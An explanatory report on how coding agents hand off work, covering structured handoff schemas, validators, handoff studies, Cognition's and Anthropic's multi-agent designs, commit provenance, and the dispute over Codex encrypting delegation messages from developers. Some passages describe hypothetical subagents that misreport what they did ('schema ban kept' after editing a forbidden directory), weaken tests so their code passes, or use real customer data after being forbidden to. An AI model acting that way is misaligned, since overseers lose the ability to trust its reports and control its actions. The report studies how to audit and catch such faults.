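|---|---|---|
| Delegation answered | m2 | Harness |
| Status | Complete | Subagent |
| Constraints | Schema ban kept | Subagent |
| Interfaces as built | `session_lifetime`: whole number, in seconds | Subagent |
| Files changed | `server/sessions/expiry.py` | Harness, from version control |
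| Evidence | t22: `test_session_expiry` passed after the last edit | Harness, from the command record |
| Uncertainty | Not tested with the browser code | Subagent |
| Changes to the plan | Stored expiry times in the existing session record, so no new column was necessary | Subagent |

The harness already records which files changed and which commands succeeded, so it can fill in those entries itself and the subagent can't get them wrong. Every message passes through the harness, so it can also run the validator. *LLM-X* (2026), a design for communication among people's personal agents, similarly has gateways validate each message against its schema before admitting it.

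Suppose the orchestrator lists `session_lifetime` in both delegation messages but leaves the unit blank. The validator rejects the messages and returns an error that names the empty field. The orchestrator adds "seconds", and both subagents start with the same unit. If neither message mentions `session_lifetime`, the server subagent might later report it in seconds and the client subagent in milliseconds. The validator finds the conflict before the orchestrator combines the two halves, provided both reports use the same name for it.

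### What a validator can and cannot check

A validator can reliably check that a required field is present, that its value has the right type and that files belong to the right subagent. It would reject a session lifetime without a unit, or a second delegation that gave `server/sessions/` to the client subagent. When the server subagent finishes, the validator can compare the files it changed with the files it owned. This would reveal an edit under `db/` even if the subagent reported "schema ban kept". The comparison happens after the edit, so preventing the edit requires a permission rule.

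Such checks can't establish that an entry is true. The client subagent could report "seconds" but write code that counts in milliseconds. The units in the two reports would match, and the login feature would still be broken. A validator also can't judge whether evidence is relevant. It can confirm that a test ran and passed, but not that the test would have failed if sessions had expired at the wrong time. *Bounded Loops* (2026) makes the same distinction for a harness that keeps a receipt for each check. The receipt proves that the work passed the check, but a check that accepts defective work also produces a receipt.

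Completeness is also hard to check, because if an orchestrator lists no interfaces, there is no empty unit field for a check to find. Chen and colleagues tested a set of checks that included searching the user's request for words of obligation, such as "must", that no recorded requirement covered. With no attacker present, the checks refused 45.8% of requests when the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote the requirements, and 11.1% and 22.2% with two other small models. Correct completions fell by at most 8.3 percentage points, so most of the refused runs would not have ended correctly. A search for "must" could have caught a missing schema ban, but not the missing unit, because the user never mentioned one.

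### Structured notes when one coding agent takes over from another

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) reports the most direct test of structured messages in coding. The title refers to the extra work an agent must do when its predecessor leaves too little information. The study used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software that judges each fix with hidden tests. The tasks came from two difficulty groups, which the benchmark rates at 15 minutes to an hour and one to four hours.

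An agent running Qwen3.6-27B started each task. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after the first test or build result following an edit, and after its first edit in response to a failure. All 75 runs reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, which gave 181 handoff points. At 110 of them the work was unfinished, at 61 the problem was already solved, and at 10 the first agent had broken something that used to work.

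At each point, the researchers froze the files and gave them to a successor, along with the original task and one of four views of the earlier work:

- The repository alone, with no account of what the first agent had done.
- The raw trace, with every command, result and edit up to the interruption.
- Summary notes, which a model wrote in free prose from the trace.
- Structured notes with fixed fields. Software filled in the changed files, the latest test command, its result and whether the task still needed work. A model filled in the work completed, the remaining uncertainty, what might need undoing and the recommended next step.

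Every successor was also told to treat the earlier agent's account as historical notes and to verify important claims. Four views at 181 points gave 724 takeover runs for each successor model, or 2,172 across three models. The table below gives the share of runs that passed the benchmark's tests and the median number of events (the successor's actions and the results its tools returned).

| What the successor received | Qwen: solved | Qwen: events | Gemma: solved | Gemma: events | Devstral: solved | Devstral: events |
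|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 42.5% | 49 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 44.2% | 33 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 43.6% | 39 | 44.8% | 125 |

Successors did less work when they had any account of the earlier work. Compared with having the repository alone, the median number of events fell by 20 to 59%, and the prompt tokens the successor used over its whole run fell by 42 to 63%. The raw trace had by far the longest opening prompt, with a median of 87,000 characters against about 10,000 for either kind of notes, but it still reduced total prompt tokens because successors explored much less. The token counts exclude the tokens used to write the notes.

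The gains in solved tasks were smaller. The raw trace raised the solve rate by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, a statistically significant gain for all three successors. Notes of either kind produced a significant gain only for Devstral. Much of Devstral's gain came from leaving correct work alone. When the problem was already solved, it kept the solution in 77.0% of runs with only the repository and in 93.4% with structured notes.

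Structured notes did not consistently beat free summaries. Over 181 runs, Qwen and Gemma each solved one fewer task with structured notes than with summaries, while Devstral solved two more. All three took slightly more events with the notes. The timing of the handoff may matter. When it came after the first test or build result, all three successors solved more tasks with structured notes, by one, three and four tasks out of 75. When it came after the first edit, when there was little test evidence to record, all three solved fewer. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

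Individual cases show how a fixed format can help or hurt. In one task from the documentation tool Sphinx, only the successor with structured notes succeeded. Its notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the unfinished fix. In a task from the testing tool pytest, successors with the raw trace or a free summary succeeded, while the one with structured notes failed because those notes left the test status unclear. A schema should therefore have room for free notes, and each message should link to the trace in case it omits something important.

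The main pattern held when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each, and when all three models took turns as the first agent, for a total of 6,120 runs. But all three (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B) are small open models, much weaker than those in leading coding products. A stronger successor might recover missing information with less work, and a stronger author might write better notes in either form, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

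The experiment also didn't reproduce the conditions that caused the schema problem. Every successor received the user's original request word for word, so it could still see any restriction the notes omitted. In the login example, the server subagent may learn of the schema ban only from the orchestrator's message. The study also measured how well another agent could continue the work, not how quickly an auditor could find a fault in the notes.

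### When agents fill in the fields wrongly

The main objection to schemas is that an agent will put something plausible in every field, whether or not it is right. Developers can force a model's output to fit a schema, so a completed field may show only that the model had to write something. Agents could come to write "Uncertainty: none known" routinely, without checking whether it is true.

Chen and colleagues offer the best evidence on this, although their tasks were synthetic office decisions about matters such as access rights and payments. An orchestrator read a request that mixed two mandatory requirements with preferences, background and a withdrawn draft rule. It passed the requirements to two workers and to a final agent that combined their proposals. In one format, it wrote free text. In another, it listed the requirements in JSON. In a third, it paired a quotation for each requirement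 with a formula, and software tested the final decision against the formulas. If a decision failed, the final agent had one chance to repair it before the system refused to act. The results without an attacker were:

| Model and format | Broke a requirement | Met all requirements | Refused or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0% |
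| Qwen3-8B, checkable formulas | 14.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, JSON | 2.8% | 97.2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, checkable formulas | 11.1% | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| gemma-4-12b, JSON | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b, checkable formulas | 16.7% | 77.8% | 5.6% |

For Qwen3-8B, putting the requirements in JSON made little difference. Adding formulas that software could test cut violations by about three-quarters, mainly because the system blocked bad decisions. The other two models rarely broke a requirement with plain JSON and did worse with the formulas. The orchestrator sometimes wrote the wrong formula, and the software then enforced it. With gpt-oss-20b, the orchestrator produced no usable record in eight of 36 tasks. The comparisons for these two models are descriptive and cover 36 tasks each, but they show that a demanding schema can introduce errors that a simpler message would avoid.

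Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's mistakes came from recording the user's preferences as mandatory requirements, while the other two models more often missed a requirement or got part of it wrong. All these entries could be well-formed, so checking only presence and type would not have caught them. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's system a record built from the correct requirements, it committed no violations, though it still refused to act in 39.6% of runs.

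Whether agents leak private facts can depend on one field. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave agents private facts and a field listing who was allowed to see each one. When the field was correct, neither of the two main models disclosed a fact to the wrong audience in 48 trials. When the researchers reversed the field's meaning, one model disclosed the fact in 44 trials and the other in 38, about as often as with no restriction. When 5% of the audience labels were wrong, the models leaked two and three times. The correct labels came from the researchers' answer key, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would fill in the field correctly. A fixed format may also fail to preserve a correct entry. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), some restrictions weakened when a model shortened a handoff, even though the handoff kept its schema.

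Li and colleagues, who studied agents that search for patterns in financial markets, say that typed records make messages easier to check and replay. The format by itself may not improve an agent's work, however. In their study, a model predicted the agents' later guidance equally well from typed records and from free text with the same information.

Results from Nguyen and colleagues seem to support fixed formats, but they don't isolate the effect of the message fields. On Claw-Eval, a benchmark whose tasks span several services and include deliberate failures, their system, running GPT-5.4, scored 72.8 with its typed message protocol and 46.7 without it. This was the largest drop from removing any one component. The protocol also required agents to accept work before starting it, submit evidence and agree to changes, and those requirements may account for some of the drop.

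The evidence favours a short schema in which software fills in whatever the harness already knows and the model fills in only what software can't. Each field the model fills in should lead to an action, such as comparing two units, protecting a directory or running a named test. A field that no program or person uses adds tokens and another chance for error. With no attacker present, Chen and colleagues' checkable format used about 22% more tokens than plain JSON.

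A wrong entry can still help an auditor. If the client subagent reports that the lifetime is in seconds but its code uses milliseconds, the auditor can compare a specific claim with the line of code that contradicts it. In free text, the subagent might not have mentioned the unit. But an auditor who trusts the entry may not look at the code.

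## The case for checking the code and sending fewer messages

Anyone can find the login fault by logging in and waiting two seconds, without reading any messages. The user asked for working software and doesn't care how well the orchestrator delegated. Some developers conclude that tests, reviews of changes and the commit history (version control's record of each saved change) are better evidence than the agents' messages, which are only claims about the code. The client subagent accurately reported that its half worked, but the report didn't help anyone discover that the two halves didn't work together.

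Beck, the programmer who popularised writing tests before code, makes this argument in *Genie lessons nobody wants agents* as a user who judges coding agents by their outcomes. Beck wanted readable code but had to watch which agent was doing what and decide when to interrupt. On this view, developers want to describe a result and learn whether it is achievable and what it would take, and having several agents is useful only if it helps deliver that.

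Other developers object to the messages themselves. They think splitting a job among agents that can't see each other's work causes faults like the logout timer, so they would use one agent or give every agent the full history.

### Cognition's argument against splitting the work

Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin. In June 2025 its co-founder Walden Yan published "Don't Build Multi-Agents", which advised most people against building such systems. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, sets out two principles:

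1. Agents should share their full context, including every file opened, question asked and answer received. Individual messages are not enough.
2. Actions carry implicit decisions, so agents that can't see each other's decisions will make conflicting ones.

Yan's example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between green pipes. The main agent assigns one subagent the background, with pipes and hitboxes (the areas where contact counts as a collision), and another the bird. The first builds something that looks like a Mario level, and the second draws a bird from a different game. Each subagent had only the main agent's instructions to work from, and the main agent is left with two pieces that don't fit together.

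Giving both subagents the full history would help them understand the task, but if they work at the same time, they can still choose different styles or write the same function twice. Yan therefore prefers to run them in sequence, so the second sees everything the first did. On a long job, the accumulated history outgrows the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to pick out what to keep. Yan says this takes a lot of work but makes sense for Cognition because it wants Devin to handle harder and harder tasks.

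In the login example, sharing the history would give the server subagent the schema ban in the user's own words. It wouldn't give either subagent the time unit, because nobody had chosen one when they started. Working in sequence would probably solve that, since the client subagent could read the finished server code and see that 1800 meant seconds. But compressing the history brings back the original risk, because the word "until" can be lost from a summary passed between two agents or between two stages of one agent's work.

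An auditor also has less to do when there is one agent, because there is one transcript in a single order and no delegation messages to compare with the user's request. Yan supports the argument only with an example and Cognition's experience, but controlled experiments on pairs of coding agents test it more directly.

### Anthropic's research system

A day after Yan's post, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a product that did what Yan advised against. A lead agent plans a search, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they return. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing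 up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Some of that gain may come from doing more computation. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. They typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token count alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

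The result is also weak evidence about coding. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* compares the two posts and points out that agents that mainly read are easier to combine than agents that write. Subagents looking up different companies don't have to produce code that fits together, as subagents writing parts of the same program do. Anthropic itself said that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could truly run in parallel than research did, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other in real time.

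Anthropic's experience gives some support to sending fewer messages. Willison (2025) quotes the company's finding that early agents distracted each other with excessive updates. Part of the remedy was a fuller delegation message, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, accepts saving context, working in parallel and specialisation as reasons to split work, but it advises starting with a single agent, which is close to Yan's position.

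### How Cognition changed its position

In March 2026 Cognition released a feature that lets one Devin delegate to others. According to Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), the main session divides a task, gives each piece to a Devin on its own virtual machine, and resolves conflicts between the results. It can also send them corrections partway through. Cognition's reason is that an agent with too much in one session loses focus, which was also Anthropic's reason for using subagents.

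Cognition (2026) announced the change of position on 22 April, ten months after the original post. Yan wrote on Cognition's blog that "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". "Single-threaded" means one agent at a time makes the changes, while others advise it or check its work.

The best-documented example is code review. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of Yan's April post, describes a reviewer that starts with a clean context and sees only the changes Devin made. It finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a set of changes proposed for merging), and about 58% of those bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. The clean context deliberately departs from Yan's first principle. Without the coder's history, the reviewer has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it can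 question choices the coder took for granted. It also avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with a very long context.

The reviewer still needs a message channel to be useful. Devin uses the user's instructions to filter the findings, because otherwise it might "fix" something the user wanted or go beyond the task. In the login example, a clean-context reviewer might find the timer bug and also recommend a new database column for expiry times. Only an agent that knows about the schema ban could reject the second suggestion. The figures, which come from Cognition, show that the reviewer finds real bugs, but they don't include the number of false alarms, so it's unclear how much filtering the findings need.

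Managed Devins fit the single-writer rule less well, because several of them edit code at once. Cognition's sample tasks include replacing an icon library and refactoring independent batches of components, where one piece rarely depends on a decision made in another. A login feature split between server and browser is harder because the two parts depend on each other. ZenML describes an open problem in how a child agent can report a discovery that should change the other child agents' work.

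Cognition has also tried letting any Devin message any other. *The Age of Async Agents*, Latent Space's interview with Yan and the developer Cole Murray, reports that this created chaos. Having one Devin manage others in relative isolation has proved more practical. Users can still inspect each managed Devin's work through a link, and the main Devin can read the others' full histories to see where they got stuck.

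### Sixteen agents sharing a repository

The most ambitious example of coordinating through code is a C compiler that Claude agents built without an orchestrator. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

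Carlini built no channel for messages between the agents. Each worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code, and repeated the same steps:

1. It claimed a task by adding a text file to a folder named `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose another.
2. It did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result to the shared repository and removed its claim.
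3. The harness started a new session in a fresh container, and the cycle began again.

Agents had no memory of earlier sessions, so they learned the state of the project from README files and progress notes that Carlini had told them to maintain. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. These notes served as handoff messages for whichever agent opened them next.

Carlini put most of the effort into tests and other feedback. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault involved the files that the new compiler had handled, and further runs could narrow it down. This let the agents work on different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately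 but failed together, as the two halves of the login feature do, and finding them took an additional search. The method locates faults without reference to what the agents wrote, but it depends on having a trusted compiler to substitute, and a new login feature has no such reference version.

An auditor of the compiler can reconstruct a good deal from the repository. Its history shows the tasks agents claimed, every change they uploaded, and the notes at each commit. The auditor can also restore any old version and rerun the tests, which can identify the commit that broke a feature. Others can judge the product directly. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

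The repository doesn't show why an agent chose one design over another, which notes it had read, or what it tried and abandoned before uploading anything. If one agent overwrote another's fix, the history shows that the fix was lost but not whether the agent that overwrote it knew about it. Session logs might answer these questions, but the harness named each session's log after the commit the session started from, so agents that started from the same commit would produce logs with the same name. An auditor who collected the logs in one place would need another way to tell them apart.

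These gaps matter less here than in most coding systems. Every agent received the same standing instructions from a file, so no orchestrator could reword Carlini's requirements. In the login example, the orchestrator writes two different messages, neither of which appears in the code.

### Tracing a line of code to a message

Commit-level provenance is meant to close this gap by recording where each change came from. Git already shows who committed a line and when. A provenance record can add which agent wrote it, for what task, and on whose instructions.

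Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), which Cognition and other companies support, proposes a common format for part of this. It is unrelated to AlSayyad and colleagues' logging package of almost the same name. The format links ranges of lines in a file to the model and conversation that produced them. The table below gives a fuller record for the logout timer and shows which parts the January draft covers.

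| Field | Value for the logout timer | Place in Agent Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 9c27e10 | Optional field |
| File and lines | `client/session.js`, lines 12 to 24 | Required field |
| Model | The exact version that wrote the lines | Optional field |
| Conversation | Link to the client subagent's transcript | Optional field |
| Agent | client | No dedicated field; can go in the metadata |
| Task | Log users out when their session expires | No dedicated field; can go in the metadata |
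| Delegation message | m3 | No dedicated field; can go in a list of related links |

Suppose a user complains about being logged out. The auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Line 18 of `client/session.js` passes `session_lifetime` straight to a JavaScript timer. The command `git blame`, which finds the last commit to change a line, returns 9c27e10.
2. The provenance record for that commit and file has a range that includes line 18. It leads to the client subagent and message m3.
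3. The text of m3 is "Log users out in the browser when their session expires. The server will send `session_lifetime`." It gives no unit.
4. The same search on the server line that sends 1800 leads to the server subagent and m2, which also gives no unit. The orchestrator wrote both messages.

A developer could fix the bug after the first step by multiplying the number by 1,000. The other steps show what to change to prevent it from recurring. If m3 had specified seconds, the client subagent would have ignored a clear instruction, and a better delegation message wouldn't have helped. A developer can also use the record to trace the forbidden database column from commit 4be91d7 to the delegation message that omitted the schema ban.

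The harness can create these links because it tracks which agent made each edit and which message started that agent's work. It should link each range of lines separately, since an orchestrator may put both subagents' edits into one commit. Even then, the link shows only that the message came before the change, not that the message's wording caused the bug.

Some changes are hard to trace. If a subagent deletes a security check, no line remains for `git blame` to examine, so the auditor has to search older versions. Developers also often rebase their work, which gives the rewritten commits new identifiers, so records that use the old ones no longer match the branch's commits. Cursor leaves rebasing and storage to the people who implement its format, but the format allows a hash of the lines themselves, which can help find them after they move.

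The smallest valid Agent Trace record shows only that an AI wrote certain lines of a file at a certain time. That would separate human code from AI code but wouldn't help with either login fault. Other developers want to keep much more of the conversation. Latent Space's interview describes GitAI, which stores the prompts given to an agent in git's metadata, where later agents and reviewers can read them. Zed's *Software Is Made Between Commits* contends that the conversation is becoming the true source of software and that git was never designed to follow it. Zed is building a product to do so, which gives it an interest in finding git inadequate. Still, reviewers who check the code instead of the messages need some of the conversation to explain why a line exists.

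### Faults that tests catch and faults they miss

Tests that run the parts together catch many faults that begin in messages. Neither subagent's own tests did this. An end-to-end test would start the server, log in through a browser and check that the session was still open two seconds later. It could then move the clock forward 31 minutes and check that the session had closed. The table compares such evidence for several faults.

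| Fault | What the code and its history show | What only messages or command records show |
|---|---|---|
| The server sends seconds and the browser expects milliseconds | The end-to-end test fails | Whether anyone told either subagent the unit |
| The browser code reads a field that the server never sends | The end-to-end test fails | Which name each subagent received |
| A new feature breaks an old one | An existing test fails on the new commit | Whether another agent had warned about it |
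| The server subagent changes the schema too early | All tests pass, but the commit history shows the early change | Whether the orchestrator passed on the ban |
| A subagent weakens a test so that its code passes | The test passes, but a reviewer can see the edit | Whether another agent asked for it |
| A subagent runs its tests on real customer data after being told to use a copy | Nothing | That it happened, and who had forbidden it |

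The early schema change is the hardest case for the argument from outcomes. Suppose the server subagent adds the column at 10:05 and the migration test passes at 10:40. The finished program can be identical to one from a run that obeyed the user, in which case no test of it would show that a handoff lost the restriction altogether. Someone reading the commit history could notice the order of events, but only if they already know about the ban and nobody has since merged the two commits into one.

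The C compiler is a real example of software that works despite breaking a restriction. Carlini had asked for a compiler written from scratch with no dependencies, but it calls GCC to produce the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors. That code must fit in 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler produced more than 60. A test that only checks whether Linux starts would pass. Reading the code or testing on a machine without GCC would reveal the fault without a message log, but somebody has to remember the requirement and check for it.

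Code can also get worse while its tests still pass. Yan described an internal experiment in which Cognition's agents built products and merged their own changes without review. As of December 2025, this worked for about two weeks. By then, changing a button's colour could mean finding ten separate implementations, one of them a slightly different shade. Late in the compiler project, Carlini found that new features often broke old ones, and added automatic tests that blocked such commits. Carlini also warns against treating a passing test suite as proof that autonomous agents have finished the work.

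Reviewing every change may be no less work than reading messages. Anthropic says its merges per day grew more than tenfold, which made source control its biggest development bottleneck. At that volume, people will rely on automated reviewers for the code, just as they would for message logs.

A developer can turn some restrictions into automatic checks. A rule in the repository could reject any change under `db/` until `test_migration` has passed, and it would stop the server subagent regardless of its instructions. Such a rule protects better than a log, which can only show afterwards that the ban was not passed on. But the user typed the ban into a conversation, and if the orchestrator writes the rule, it can leave out or misstate the ban there too.

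## The case for withholding message text, and the Codex dispute

When the server subagent edits the schema too early, a developer needs the delegation message to find out whether the orchestrator passed on the user's ban. Codex used to save the text of these messages on the developer's machine. In June 2026 OpenAI began encrypting it so that only its own servers can decrypt it. OpenAI gave no reason, so the arguments for withholding the text come mainly from outsiders guessing at it.

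### How the encryption spread

OpenAI merged the change into Codex's public code on 5 June. It applies to MultiAgentV2, the newer of Codex's two systems for passing messages between agents. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) compares the local log before and after. A delegation that used to read "Review the authentication changes and report regressions" now appears as ciphertext, an unreadable string. The message takes this route:

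1. The orchestrator's model, which runs on OpenAI's servers, writes the delegation message.
2. OpenAI's API encrypts the message and sends the ciphertext to the Codex program on the developer's machine.
3. Codex saves the ciphertext in its log and leaves the field for readable text empty.
4. To start the subagent, Codex sends the ciphertext back to the API, which decrypts it and puts the original text in the subagent's context.

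Codex never holds the key, so a developer can't recover the text by modifying the program, even though its code is public. The encryption keeps the text from the developer, but Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* that it isn't end-to-end encryption in the usual sense, because OpenAI can read the message.

The encrypted version shipped on 8 June. Five days later, ignatremizov filed the complaint about losing the audit trail. Vaughan identifies ignatremizov as Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat. Codex had a setting to turn off MultiAgentV2, but on 4 July a user reported that the setting had no effect with GPT-5.5. According to Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026), a new release on 14 July made MultiAgentV2 compulsory for Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models. The same day, OpenAI removed task text from the list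 of running agents. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, kept the older system and its readable messages.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported in mid-July that OpenAI had apparently switched GPT-5.5 back to readable messages, but Vaughan still listed it as encrypted two days later. The Decoder also reported that some handoffs failed because the server couldn't decrypt the message, sometimes even when both agents used the same model. The log of such a run would contain a delegation that neither the subagent nor the developer could read.

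OpenAI's only reported response was that the protocol "remains under development", a statement Vaughan (2026) quotes from the trade publication InfoWorld. On 27 July, Vaughan noted that the complaint was still open and had no official answer.

OpenAI has since kept the design for newer models. In July, OpenAI wrote in its multi-agent guide that the `agent_message` item "carries an encrypted message from one agent to another". By late November, OpenAI had extended the guide to GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra and left that description unchanged. The guide doesn't explain the encryption. It also makes no exception for Luna, whose messages are readable in the Codex program but not in OpenAI's hosted multi-agent service.

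### What a developer can still read

OpenAI's guide includes a sample record of a subagent being started and sending a message. The table below shows which parts of the record the developer can read and which are ciphertext.

| Part of the record | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| The action, such as `spawn_agent`, and the agent that took it | Readable |
| The identifier that links an action to its result | Readable |
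| The new subagent's name and place in the tree | Readable |
| How much of the parent's context the subagent inherits (`fork_turns`) | Readable |
| The delegation message | Ciphertext |
| The author and recipient of a later message | Readable |
| The text of a later message | Ciphertext |
| Calls to the developer's own tools, and their results | Readable |

The `fork_turns` setting can settle some questions even when the developer can't read the message. If the server subagent adds the forbidden column and the setting is "all", the subagent had the user's ban from the start, and the developer can look for the fault in what the subagent did next. If the subagent inherited nothing, the developer can't tell whether the ban reached it.

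Reports are easier to recover than delegations. The encrypted message in OpenAI's sample goes from a subagent to the orchestrator, so reports are encrypted too, but the sample code also prints the text that each subagent writes while it works. A developer can therefore read the client subagent's account of the logout timer, but can't confirm that the orchestrator received the same words, because the message itself is encrypted.

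The guide also lists the loss of reasoning summaries, which OpenAI doesn't provide when the multi-agent feature is on. A summary might have shown whether the orchestrator's reasoning included the schema ban when it wrote to the server subagent.

The Agents API, which OpenAI released in September, is somewhat more open. Besides the saved histories, it has an `agent_message` item that, according to OpenAI, contains the text "when available". OpenAI doesn't specify in the documentation when that is, and warns that "the stream does not provide a full conversation transcript". OpenAI presents the open-source harness as giving developers a view of its core logic, but developers can't learn what a delegation message contained from the code that forwards it.

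A developer who needs the text can avoid the built-in system. Vaughan suggests running each agent as a separate Codex session and passing text from one to the next with an ordinary script, which leaves every delegation in a readable file. The developer then has to write and maintain the coordination code. Vaughan also suggests a hook, a script that Codex runs before each tool call. The hook can log the subagent's name but not its instructions, because OpenAI encrypts the message before it reaches the developer's machine.

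### Why a provider might withhold the text

Outsiders most often guess that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Decoder mentions a recent suspicion that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had distilled its open model GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A delegation message records how a strong model divides a problem and what information it passes to another agent. A competitor with thousands of these messages could train a weaker model to delegate in the same way.

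Commenters on the tech forum Hacker News also guess that OpenAI encrypts delegations to hide them from resellers. A reseller that passes its customers' requests to OpenAI can record everything that goes through, perhaps without the customers knowing, but it can't read encrypted delegations. One commenter guesses that OpenAI trained Sol and Terra specifically to coordinate subagents and wants to protect that skill. That would explain why the larger models in Codex require encryption and Luna doesn't, but so would a gradual rollout.

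Encryption would make this kind of copying harder without preventing it. Competitors can still read and train on the subagents' output, the commands they run and the finished code. OpenAI also publishes the standing instructions it gives the orchestrator and subagents, so the encryption protects only what the models write themselves. Competitors can also use Vaughan's workaround, in which the model writes its delegations as ordinary output for a script to pass on. This produces readable training data, although the model may delegate less well outside the system OpenAI built for it.

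OpenAI may also regard delegation messages as part of a model's reasoning. It already gives developers that reasoning, and an agent's compacted history, only as ciphertext. An orchestrator that has just reasoned about a bug is likely to repeat some of that reasoning when it tells a subagent where to look, so readable delegation messages could reveal some of what OpenAI withholds.

*Codex Is Still Open Source* makes a good objection, which is that reasoning stays inside one model while a delegation sets another agent to work. If the server subagent deletes a file, the delegation may have been an order to delete it, and auditors normally expect to see the orders behind an action. A provider could protect the model's reasoning by having the model leave it out of the delegation.

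The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible motive. OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate material so that the developer's program can hold it between requests and OpenAI doesn't have to store it in plain text. A customer with confidential code might want that. But privacy explains only why the message passes through the developer's machine, not why the developer can't read it there. Under the older system, Codex held the same message in readable form and sent it back when needed. Encryption is necessary only if OpenAI also wants to hide the text or stop anyone from changing it.

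Tampering with messages is a legitimate security concern. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* warns that protecting the network connection doesn't protect a message once it is in a queue. AWS recommends encrypting the message itself and signing it digitally so the recipient can verify who sent it and that nobody altered it. Without such protection, malicious software on the developer's machine could add "disable the login check" to a delegation. A signature alone would reveal the change and leave the text readable, so the risk of tampering doesn't justify hiding the message from the operator.

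All of these motives are conjecture. Only the first two, preventing distillation and protecting reasoning, give OpenAI a reason to keep the text from its own customers. Without the text, customers can't check whether they are paying for several subagents to do the same work, and they can't hand an encrypted delegation to another company's model.

### A readable copy beside the encrypted message

Remizov proposed a compromise that keeps the encryption. The orchestrator would write a readable copy of each delegation in a separate field, which is called `task_message` when the delegation starts a subagent. Codex would save the copy in its local history and traces, refuse any delegation whose copy was empty, and send only the ciphertext to the subagent. Remizov built a working version with three settings: encrypted messages alone, encrypted messages with a readable copy, and readable messages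 alone. This version limits the two fields to a combined 8 kibibytes, a little over 8,000 characters of English.

Whether OpenAI could accept this depends on its reason for encrypting the messages:

| Possible reason | Would a readable copy defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|
| Preventing distillation | Yes. A competitor could train on the copies |
| Protecting reasoning | Yes, unless the copy leaves the reasoning out, in which case the auditor doesn't get the full message |
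| Storing no plain text on OpenAI's servers | No. The copy stays on the developer's machine |
| Preventing changes to the message | No. The subagent still receives the encrypted version |

The copy could also differ from the message. In Vaughan's account of the design, the model fills in both fields, so it writes the instruction twice. Codex can check that the copy isn't empty, but it can't decrypt the message to compare the two. The model might write a summary for brevity, especially when the delegation is long, because the two fields share a size limit.

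Suppose the encrypted message tells the server subagent to store expiry times in the database, while the copy adds "without changing the schema". An auditor who reads the copy will blame the subagent for ignoring a restriction it never received. With no copy, the auditor would at least know that the answer was missing. Vaughan suggests a standing rule that the orchestrator must write a summary to a file before each delegation, but that summary could also differ from the message, and the model might fail to write it.

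OpenAI could remove this risk by making the copy itself. Its servers have the original text when they encrypt it, so they could return that text along with the ciphertext. They could also sign a hash of the text together with the message's identifier and recipient, so that an auditor could detect any later edit to the copy. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* documents a similar check in another software project. That project keeps a signed receipt for every message, and a command verifies the signatures and confirms that the run's journal refers to each message's hash. An auditor of Codex would still have to rely on OpenAI, because only OpenAI can see what the subagent received. But if the copy were wrong, the signature would show that OpenAI had vouched for it.

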